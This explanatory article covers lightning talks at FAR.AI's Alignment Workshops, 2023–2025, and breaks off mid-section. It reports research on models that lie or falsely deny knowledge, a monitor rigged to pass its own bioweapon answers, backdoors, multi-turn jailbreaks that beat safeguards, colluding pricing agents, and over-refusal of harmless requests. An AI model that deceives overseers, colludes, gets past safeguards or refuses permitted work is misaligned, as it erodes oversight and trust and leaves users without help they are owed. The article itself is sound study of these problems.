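# Lightning talks at FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, 2023–2025

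## The workshops, the five-minute format and the speakers

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does research on AI safety and brings together people who work on it. It hosts the Alignment Workshops, a series of invitation-based meetings that last a day or two and mostly take place just before a large machine learning conference. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Besides keynotes and talks of ordinary length, the programmes include blocks of lightning talks, which last about five minutes each and usually cover one paper or one proposal. FAR.AI posts recordings of many of them. Together, the lightning talks from New Orleans (December 2023), Vienna (July 2024) and Singapore (April 2025) are a compact record of what safety researchers thought worth presenting to their colleagues.

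A few terms come up in nearly all of these talks. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text; chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with additional training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and is a large part of why chatbots are polite. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Red-teaming is searching for a model's failures before others find them.

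### From San Francisco to Seoul

FAR.AI began in July 2022, according to its round-up *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), and had a team of 12 by the end of 2023. The workshops started outside FAR.AI, when researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first one in San Francisco on 27–28 February 2023. Eighty machine learning researchers attended, and FAR.AI now lists the meeting in *Past Events* as the first of the series.

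The first workshop, in San Francisco, had a block of lightning talks on each day, 19 talks in all. FAR.AI's page for the meeting, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, has one recording per block. FAR.AI hosted the second workshop, in New Orleans, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $166,500 for it.

The attendance figures and talk counts below are the organiser's own. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) gives those for New Orleans, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) those for Vienna, and *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI Staff, 2025) those for Singapore.

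| Workshop | Date | Conference it preceded | Participants | Lightning talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 | 25 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 | 12 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 | 20 |

(NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three big general conferences in machine learning. Many of the people in the room would have been travelling to them anyway.)

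Lightning talks were a large part of the program at these workshops. New Orleans had 25 of them alongside one keynote and 12 longer presentations, Vienna had 12 alongside 11 invited speakers, and in Singapore they made up a little under half of the "over 40 presentations" that FAR.AI counted. Twenty-five talks of five minutes take just over two hours, and in New Orleans they let about one in six participants address the room. In Vienna, nearly 100 people stayed the following day for an informal "unconference" with another 18 lightning talks. FAR.AI's account of the workshop doesn't list the speakers or topics of those 18.

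Other meetings in the series kept the format. The Santa Cruz workshop, on 24–25 October 2024, drew 160 people, and *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) lists 16 lightning talks over the two days. The San Diego workshop, on 1–2 December 2025, again just before NeurIPS, drew over 300 people, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI Staff, 2025) lists 18 lightning talks. The London workshop, on 2–3 March 2026, drew more than 200 people and had 19 lightning talks (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). The Seoul workshop, held alongside ICML on 6 July 2026, drew nearly 200 people, but *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) does not separate short talks from long ones.

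The Vienna workshop had 20 fewer people than the earlier one in New Orleans, so the series did not grow with every meeting. In *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, called Vienna and Santa Cruz its largest Alignment Workshops yet, but this is correct only for Santa Cruz.

### What fits into five minutes

FAR.AI states the five-minute length only for the Singapore talks. For the two earlier workshops, the best evidence is the transcripts, which are consistent with that length. Three of them run to about 700 to 900 words, or four to six minutes at a brisk pace. The organisers grouped the talks into blocks. Vienna had a morning and an afternoon block, and Singapore had a morning block of ten talks, an afternoon block of four and a governance block of five.

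Speakers used the slot in different ways. Michaud (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered "a little taste" of a paper on what neural networks learn as they grow, which he and his co-authors were presenting at NeurIPS that week. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, covered a finished paper, another due out the following Tuesday and a project he had only begun, all on making models withstand attack. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had no paper and wanted feedback on a preliminary idea about AI systems that ask for human approval. He called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways".

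Several of these speakers ended by inviting people to talk with them. Michaud said he wanted to chat with anyone who had thoughts on finding the right units to study inside a network. Casper told people to find him, and offered stickers and a Google Doc about his next project.

The short format makes the recordings less useful to later viewers. Michaud mentioned that one of his starting points, the idea that particular abilities change in kind as models grow, had become "slightly controversial", but he moved on "for the sake of time". None of the three transcripts includes a question from the audience, so they don't record any objections people may have had. A lightning talk is good evidence of what a researcher was working on and cared about at the time, but readers need the paper, if there is one, to judge whether the result holds up.

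### How complete the record is

FAR.AI published written recaps six to eight weeks after each workshop: New Orleans on 6 February 2024, Vienna on 9 September 2024 (the date Tan gives) and Singapore on 4 June 2025. Each recap points to recordings on FAR.AI's website and on YouTube. On the website, a talk usually has its own page with a transcript, and the catalogue *All Recordings* sorts the talks by topic. The archive is extensive but incomplete, with the most gaps for New Orleans.

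For New Orleans, Tan counted 38 talks: a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. The session page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, has 35 recordings, so at least three talks are missing. One of the 35, "Optimized Misalignment" by Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, may not belong there, since a talk by Dragan with that title opened the Santa Cruz meeting ten months later. The page doesn't separate the lightning talks from the longer ones, but Tan gives the topics of four lightning talks (a complex systems view of AI, risks from many interacting AI systems, the foundations of cooperative AI, and keeping humans in the loop). These match recordings by Irina Rish, Lewis Hammond, Vincent Conitzer and John Schulman. Michaud's talk is almost certainly another lightning talk, judging by its length and hurried delivery.

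The record for Vienna is more complete. Tan reported 12 lightning talks but described 11. Tan may have counted speakers, since Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley gave one talk together, making 12 speakers in all. The session page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, includes ten of the 11 talks. The missing one is Luketina and Bradley's update from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Gaps like this may exist because some talks were off the record. According to FAR.AI's event page *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything at that workshop was off the record unless a speaker in the main room chose otherwise. It is unclear whether that rule already applied in Vienna.

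FAR.AI Staff's recap of the Singapore workshop mentions twenty lightning talks but lists 19, all of which are on the session page, *Singapore Alignment Workshop*. The general page for the series, *Alignment Workshop*, gives the number of speakers as "more than 20 researchers", but it is probably less reliable because it also places the workshop before NeurIPS instead of ICLR. The recap and the recordings do not always match. For example, the recap describes Mark Brakel's talk as an account of how large AI companies resist regulation, while the session page lists it as "The White House AI Action Plan".

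It is safer to date each talk by its workshop than by the date on its recording. Nearly all the New Orleans recordings are dated 9 December 2023 and nearly all the Vienna ones 20 July 2024, in both cases the day before the workshop opened. The Singapore workshop lasted a single day, but its morning talks are dated 22 April and its afternoon talks 23 April, which looks like a time-zone error. FAR.AI filed Casper's Vienna talk under 25 October 2024, the second day of the Santa Cruz workshop, but in his Santa Cruz talk, *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper (2024) recalled giving "a quick lightning talk" at the previous workshop in Vienna.

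### Who chose the speakers, and who they were

At least two of the three workshops had a program committee. Vienna's five members were Gleave, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, Nitarshan Rajkumar of the UK AI Safety Institute and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Singapore's four were Gleave, Diyi Yang of Stanford, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Some committee members were also speakers, including Knox and Hadfield-Menell, who had both spoken in New Orleans, and Phuong, who gave one of the longer talks in Vienna.

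People who want to attend fill in a form to express interest, and all three recaps invite readers to do so for future workshops. FAR.AI now uses a single form for attendees and speakers. It does not explain how a committee uses those forms to choose the lightning talks, or how many speakers the committee approaches directly.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) gives an applicant's view of the 2026 London workshop, though its details may not hold for earlier years. The writer was a newcomer on a Cambridge research fellowship. The application form had questions about her background, her goals for the event and the people she hoped to meet. Roughly 15% of the fellows on her programme who applied got an invitation. She remembers the shorter talks lasting about ten minutes, so they may have become longer by then. She found them a quick survey of the field but thought the conversations were more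 valuable.

Both students and senior researchers gave five-minute talks. Michaud introduced himself in New Orleans as a PhD student at MIT, and Casper, who spoke in Vienna, was an MIT student under Hadfield-Menell. Schulman, introduced on the podcast TalkRL as a cofounder of OpenAI, had the same kind of slot, as did Rish and Conitzer, both professors of long standing.

The speakers cannot be properly counted by career stage. The lists for Vienna and Singapore, together with the five speakers identified above for New Orleans, include 34 different people. The stage at the time is clear for five of them: two PhD students (Michaud and Casper) and three established figures (Schulman, Rish and Conitzer). It is unclear for the other 29, including Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who closed the morning block in Vienna. FAR.AI's recaps of these workshops give the lightning speakers' names and topics, but seldom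 their employers and never their career stages. The five known cases show that the slots were not reserved for beginners, but they are far too few to estimate what share beginners got.

Several speakers moved between formats. Been Kim, Roger Grosse, Sam Bowman and Zico Kolter gave lightning talks in San Francisco and then spoke in the main sessions in New Orleans. Casper gave a lightning talk in Vienna and then longer talks in Santa Cruz and Singapore. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois went from a lightning talk in Santa Cruz to a main session in Singapore, then back to a lightning talk in San Diego.

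## New Orleans, December 2023: what models learn and whether they know the truth

The New Orleans recordings include interpretability talks by Atticus Geiger, on causal explanations of what a network computes, and Johannes von Oswald, on how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Brad Knox and Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about learning from human preferences. *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* also lists several talks on interactions between AI systems, including one by Christian Schroeder de Witt on agents that secretly collude. Gillian Hadfield proposed a national AI registry, according to Tan.

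### The quantization model

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls smoothly and predictably, following a power law, as developers add training data or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Particular abilities don't always improve so smoothly. A small model may fail at nearly every sum, while a larger one built the same way gets most of them right.

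Michaud offered a way for both to be true. He supposed that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numerical sequence, and that a network has either learned a piece or it hasn't. He called the pieces "quanta", after Max Planck's idea in 1900 that energy comes in chunks. Some pieces help with far more predictions than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a bigger network or a longer training run adds less useful ones. The smooth curve would then be an average over many small jumps.

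To get a power law out of this, he needed one more assumption, about frequency. Number the pieces from the most used to the least used, and let the share of predictions that depend on piece k be proportional to 1/k^(a+1), for some positive number a. Assume also that each prediction depends on only one piece, and that every piece lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Once a network has learned the first n pieces, the loss it could still get rid of is proportional to the combined frequency of the pieces it lacks:

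sum of 1/k^(a+1) over all k > n ≈ ∫ from n to ∞ of dx/x^(a+1) = 1/(a·n^a)

So the remaining loss falls roughly as n^-a. If a = 1, the frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. The pieces after the tenth add up to about 0.095, and those after the hundredth to about 0.010, so learning ten times as many pieces leaves about a tenth of the loss. The hundredth piece may make a dramatic difference to the few predictions that depend on it, but it subtracts only 0.0001 from the total, which is too little to notice in the average.

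The paper, by Michaud and three co-authors, relates the number of pieces learned, n, to network size and the amount of training data. If every piece uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the loss falls with exponent a. If a piece must appear in the training data some fixed number of times before the network learns it, reaching piece n takes an amount of data proportional to n^(a+1), and the loss falls with the smaller exponent a/(a+1). With a = 1, cutting the remaining loss to a tenth takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data.

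They first tested this on a toy task made of 500 puzzles. In each one, the network receives 100 random bits and must compute whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Extra input bits indicate which puzzle applies, and the puzzles' frequencies follow a power law (a = 0.4). The loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of puzzle frequency, and the average loss over all 500 followed a power law. This is only a proof of concept, because Michaud and his co-authors built the data to have the structure the hypothesis requires.

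It is much harder to establish whether ordinary text has that structure, and Michaud admitted in the talk that it was "kind of complicated". For the paper, he and his co-authors measured the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) across different sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so ten times the parameters removes only about 17% of it. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the hypothesis predicts. On most it dropped at several sizes, and their explanation is that most predictions draw on several pieces at once. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be made up of many small jumps.

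They also tried to find the pieces. For each prediction they computed the gradient, which describes how to change every parameter to improve that prediction. Two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same mechanism inside the network. They grouped 10,000 tokens this way in the smallest Pythia model, and the clusters often made sense. One consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. "Not all of them are meaningful," Michaud told the workshop. If cluster sizes reflect how often the model uses each piece, they should fall off with rank at a slope of about -1.08. The measured slope was -1.24, which they count as agreement because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the exponent a is the slope's magnitude minus one. The theory predicted 0.08 and the clusters gave 0.24, so the uncertainty is more than twice the predicted value.

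Michaud called the hypothesis "an optimistic story" for interpretability. Researchers in that field usually pick a part of a network and ask what it does, or pick a behaviour and look for its cause. If models consist of separable pieces, researchers could instead list the pieces and understand a network by studying each one. In the paper, he and his co-authors called the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption". They also doubted that the pieces were independent.

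Later work supports the idea that models learn in steps, but challenges the idea that the steps are independent. The best evidence for steps comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), for which Wang, Yang and colleagues did over 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They followed the loss on individual tokens and found that it typically stays on a plateau, drops within a limited stretch of training and then levels off. The timing of the drops follows a power law, and from the timing alone they could largely reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. The loss on the same token also dropped at a similar point in separate runs, which suggests that the drops aren't just noise from a single run, a possibility Michaud's paper had left open.

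Chance does seem to matter for whole abilities, as opposed to single tokens. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points and found that performance on the same kind of task improved suddenly with scale in some runs and smoothly in others. They argue that the probability of a good outcome changes continuously with model size.

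As for independence, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models from four families. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order). They mostly learned combined tasks, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, after the component tasks. The similarity in order disappears if "learned" means reaching some fraction of the model's own best score.

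Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, reworked the theory to allow for prerequisites. In their version, the time to learn a piece is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the piece is useful. A network that has to compute the eighth power of a number may do better to learn squaring first, even if it never has to output a square. In a toy task, they reversed the order of learning by changing how often compound puzzles appeared relative to the simpler puzzles they were built from. So frequency alone determines the order only when the pieces are about equally hard.

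Other researchers now apply the hypothesis in their own work. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why more expressive network designs should get more out of the same budget. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on a limited stock of text. A shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the standard formula cannot represent because it adds separate terms for size and data. The researchers' formula, based on the skill-learning picture, fits better than both the standard one and the version Michaud published in 2026.

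None of this establishes that each step in learning corresponds to a separate module that someone could find and read, which is the result interpretability researchers would most like to have. Minniti and colleagues have come closest, with an understandable reconstruction of a network that turns numerals into English number names, a much simpler task than a chatbot's.

### Asking a model and probing it

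A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to read off some property, such as whether a statement is true. By 2023 several groups had noticed that probes gave slightly more accurate answers than the models did when asked directly. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and is saying something else. Casper (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, thought this was usually the wrong conclusion. (His was probably a lightning talk too, since he promised one takeaway "in the next few minutes". He had skipped the conference in Singapore where the paper was appearing in order to give it.)

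To illustrate the gap, Casper used round numbers, describing a model that is right about 70% of the time and a probe that is right about 75%. The measured numbers come from the paper behind the talk, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023). *Cognitive Dissonance* compared the two methods on the language models GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). The last column shows the result of combining the model's and the probe's answers in a weighted average, where this improved on the probe.

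| Questions | Model | Asking (% correct) | Probing (% correct) | Both (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe always did better than asking the model, by less than a point in one case and more than 20 in another. The big gaps were on CREAK, where asking the model worked hardly better than chance. Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt template in each experiment and suspected that a better one would have changed the CREAK results substantially.

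Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the two methods disagree, so the researchers also looked at how confident each was. In one of their examples, the model answered yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting sang in a band called The Police), while the probe answered no. When the model was confidently wrong, they called the disagreement confabulation if the probe was unsure and "deception" (their quotation marks) if the probe was confidently right. They called it heterogeneity when the probe did better on some groups of questions and the model on others.

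If models were hiding what they knew, "deception" cases should make up much of the disagreement. These cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number, and it also had many cases in which the probe, not the model, was wrong. Liu and colleagues treated the "deception" pattern as necessary for lying but not sufficient.

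The probe's advantage was mostly better calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives an answer 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. The probes came close to this, but the models did not, except to some extent on SciQ. This is because the probe had been trained on many labelled examples of this kind of question and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, the model's own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ, an exception Casper left out of the talk. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since fine-tuning can adjust the whole network and a probe only reads from it, but it still largely explains the probe's advantage. Casper mentioned a similar result for a method of searching for knowledge without labels, the subject of Vikrant Varma's talk in Vienna.

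GPT2-XL and GPT-J were not trained as assistants, and nobody had given them a reason to lie. Researchers now have models that do lie, and they now start by establishing what a model believes from its behaviour, then test whether a probe detects when it says otherwise. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it says consistently when under no pressure to lie. This avoids the circularity Casper worried about, in which the probe is the only evidence that the model knew its statement was false.

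Probes do poorly on these tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the hardest lies in Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown that it does know. On these, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, scores 0.12, which means it usually ranks honest answers above lies. Al Zami and colleagues built better detectors from the model's internal activity during role-play, but found that on these lies the detectors mostly tracked the wording of a denial. Many lies and honest answers in this set are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." With the detectors set to flag only 1% of honest answers as lies, each of the six caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

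von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, have a good explanation of what goes wrong. They had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on the answers. Most looked fine at first, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But the true answers all came with an ordinary prompt and the false ones with a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the role-play prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

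Another of their tests asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and offers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly every earlier probe scored the obedient answer above the true one. Models usually tell the truth and follow instructions at the same time, so training a probe on ordinary examples doesn't separate the two. The group's own probe, trained on examples in which the instruction demands a false answer, scored 0.98 on the role-play answers, and still did when both kinds of answer followed the same prompt. This is an improvement, but the probe also classifies false statements as lies when an actor would be right to say them, and von Klinski and colleagues expect further confusions they haven't found.

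FAR.AI's Deception Team is more hopeful. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), they argue that a model that keeps up a consistent false story probably has to represent the truth internally, where a probe could find it. The main alternative is to have a second model read the first one's output. To show how that can fail, the team built a monitor that judged nearly everything correctly but always passed its own answers about bioweapons as safe. Their argument is a reason to keep working on probes, but it is not evidence that today's probes work. Their remark that simple probes "have performed well so far" is hard to reconcile with the stress tests later that year.

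Casper advised combining methods and not favouring a technique merely because it looks inside the model, and later results support this advice. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the strongest detector overall in Liars' Bench was a language model reading the transcript, although it could not catch the false denials of knowledge. They also describe a 2026 lie-detection competition with a track for methods that use a model's internals. The winning method in that track's held-out round scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, which is similar to asking the model directly.

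### Risks from many interacting systems

Lewis Hammond's talk, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", was about what can go wrong between several models, whereas Michaud and Casper each studied one model at a time. In February 2025, Hammond and a large group of co-authors published a report with the same title that sorts these failures by the incentives of the systems involved.

Miscoordination is a failure among systems that have the same goal. Two driverless cars built to let an ambulance through may still block it if one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. Conflict arises when goals differ, as when two countries' military systems respond to each other so quickly that a minor incident escalates before an officer can step in. In collusion, the systems cooperate in a way that harms others. Pricing programs at rival petrol stations, for example, could learn to keep prices high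 without any of the owners agreeing to it. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Better communication between systems would help the two cars, but it would also make it easier for the pricing programs to collude.

The 2025 report adds seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures, including unequal information, difficulty making credible commitments, and security weaknesses that exist only when systems are connected. It describes possible problems without estimating how likely each one is. Its most useful point for developers is that a group of systems can fail even if every member passes its own safety tests. This is one argument for the shared agent infrastructure that speakers discussed in Singapore.

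## Vienna, July 2024: safeguards that hold under stress and rules that can be checked

Aditya Gopalan opened the morning block in Vienna with a talk on RLHF that accounts for uncertainty about people's preferences, and he would return to preference learning in Singapore. Oliver Klingefjord discussed which human values AI should follow, and Vincent Conitzer spoke about social choice, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Stephen Casper and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov ended the morning with talks on abilities that models have but don't show. In the afternoon, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley gave an update from the UK AI Safety Institute. Ben Bucknall and Zhaowei Zhang spoke about governance, and Alex Tamkin spoke about keeping people in control of capable systems. Vikrant Varma discussed finding out what a model knows, and Sophie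 Bridgers discussed how much people should trust AI help when they check facts.

### Hidden abilities and the factor of safety

Casper began by observing that language models are often good at things their developers have tried hard to make them bad at. Developers train chatbots to refuse to help build bombs, yet one research team after another had got such help out of them. About a week before the workshop, Gray Swan AI had released Cygnet, a model Casper called state of the art for robustness, and red-teamers got past its safeguards within about a day. His explanation was that RLHF makes a model behave well in ordinary conversations but leaves the dangerous abilities in place, and they come back under an unusual input or after a small change to the model. (FAR.AI's pages for this talk and his later one in Santa Cruz have at times carried each other's titles. The Vienna transcript is the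 one that announces a new paper for the coming Tuesday.)

Nobody can rule this out by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs 20 tokens long. Testers have to search where they expect trouble, so they will always miss some failures. Casper wanted to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and the ones they miss, and to estimate its size.

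He borrowed the idea of a safety factor from structural engineering. A building with a safety factor of five can hold five times the heaviest load its designers expect. For a language model, the extra load would be a disturbance that no user could cause by typing, such as a change to the model's internal activity while it runs or a little fine-tuning of its weights.

### Training under internal disturbance

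In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Latent adversarial training moves the disturbance inside the network. Call the first part of the network f, which turns an input x into internal activity, and the rest g, which turns that activity into an answer. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

sum over examples of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

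Here y is the answer the developers want, L is the loss, δ is the disturbance and ε limits its size. At each step the procedure finds the δ that increases L the most, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. The hope is that a small disturbance to the internal activity can trigger behaviour that would otherwise appear only with a rare prompt nobody has thought of. Some disturbances correspond to no possible input, which makes the test harsher than real use.

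Casper told the workshop that his first paper on the method had found "a much more generalizable type of robustness" than adversarial training alone gives. That is a fair description of its results on images but a generous one for text. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) measured how well each method balanced ordinary accuracy against resistance to new kinds of attack. On images, Casper's method improved the balance 68% more than adversarial training did, but with a text classifier the difference was only 1.1%. In some configurations, both methods made a language model more sensitive to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour.

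The paper he announced for that Tuesday was *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It uses a targeted version, in which δ pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer instead of just away from the right one. He said it beat an earlier defence, R2D2, with 35 to 750 times less compute, depending on how one counts. The paper's figures are similar. Compared with plain refusal training, R2D2, which generates new attack text throughout training, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network. The new method needed nine times as many, or about 730 times fewer than R2D2. It also used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2.

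However, a simpler defence that disturbs only the network's first layer also took nine times as much computation as refusal training. So the saving comes from adjusting numbers instead of searching for text, and the deeper disturbances only add robustness. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, one automated attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training and 3.3% after the full method. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

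Casper was most enthusiastic about the results on backdoors. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had shown that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, and he called the new results "about as encouraging as they could be" for solving that problem. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five models. With the trigger present, one model's safety score was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when they added latent adversarial training. They could do this without knowing the trigger, but it was too early to call the method a solution, because it required examples of the kind of harm the trigger might cause and every model in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

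The method helped less with the third use, unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. After brief retraining on the removed material, models with latent adversarial training regained 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% for models without it.

In Santa Cruz, Casper said that researchers at Scale AI had reliably got past the jailbreak defence less than a month after the release, by spreading their attacks over several turns of conversation. He recalled what Nicholas Carlini, who has spent a decade attacking such defences, had told the Vienna workshop: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in 10 years and got nowhere."

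The method is now a standard baseline for newer ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B with it and found large improvements against most attacks but little against one that uses computer code, where the average harmfulness score fell only from 22.3 to 19.2. They attribute this to the narrow set of harmful answers that the model learns to resist. The model also refused 38% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no loss of helpfulness, but they tested on different requests. Chen and colleagues' own method uses many disturbances at once, each leading to a different kind of harmful answer. With this method, the score on the code attack fell to 8.3 and the model refused 20% of the harmless requests.

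### Testing Casper's hypothesis

Casper ended his Vienna talk with a hypothesis he was about to test with Zora Che and others. He thought a model that resists changes to its activity and weights should also resist inputs nobody has foreseen. If so, developers could use tampering (changing the model itself) to estimate risks they can't find with prompts.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made 65 versions of Llama 3 8B using eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five through the input and six through tampering with the model itself, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. The table shows the original model and four of the eight methods. The last column is a score for written conversation.

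| Version | Before attack (%) | After best input attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The study found that the harshest attacks, two kinds of fine-tuning on relevant material, give a cautious upper estimate of how much knowledge input attacks can recover. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The pattern held on 60 of the 65 against input attacks contributed by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), most of which the team had never seen. Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, was better for prediction because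 its success tended to rise and fall with that of the input attacks. Adding tampering results to a model that predicted the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

The upper estimate is also very loose. Against representation rerouting, prompts recovered almost nothing, while fine-tuning recovered nearly everything. Ranking the methods by tampering alone would put rerouting below RMU, although rerouting held up better against prompts. RMU with latent adversarial training did worse than plain RMU before and after both kinds of attack, the reverse of what Sheshadri and colleagues had found on a different model.

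*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* summarized Casper's longer talk on this work as showing that most other attacks fail when tampering fails. He had predicted roughly this, but the evidence is thin because hardly any models resisted tampering. TAR did, but it could barely hold a conversation. All 65 versions also descend from a single model, and a parallel test on jailbreaks had only nine models, too few to establish a correlation. The study makes a good case for tampering as a stricter test, but it can't establish that a useful model that passed would be safe from prompts.

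Krasheninnikov's talk supported a similar conclusion. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024), he reported that a little fine-tuning usually restores an ability that a model has but doesn't display. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past several years, and offers what it describes as the first common toolkit for comparing them.

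### Looking for knowledge without labels

Casper's tests assume that someone can tell a bad answer from a good one, but Varma, of Google DeepMind, was concerned with questions where nobody can. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2024), he explained that developers can often measure how well a model performs a task without learning how it does so, and that the model's own explanation may not be honest. A probe could help, but researchers normally train probes on labelled examples, and the riskiest cases have no labels.

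Contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, was meant to work without labels showing which answers are right. For the question "Are cats mammals?", researchers add "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and record the model's internal activity for each. They then train a probe on many such pairs, requiring only that its answers be consistent. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, it should give "no" about 0.1, and it must not give both 0.5. Truth fits this pattern because one answer is right and the other wrong, so the probe might learn to detect it.

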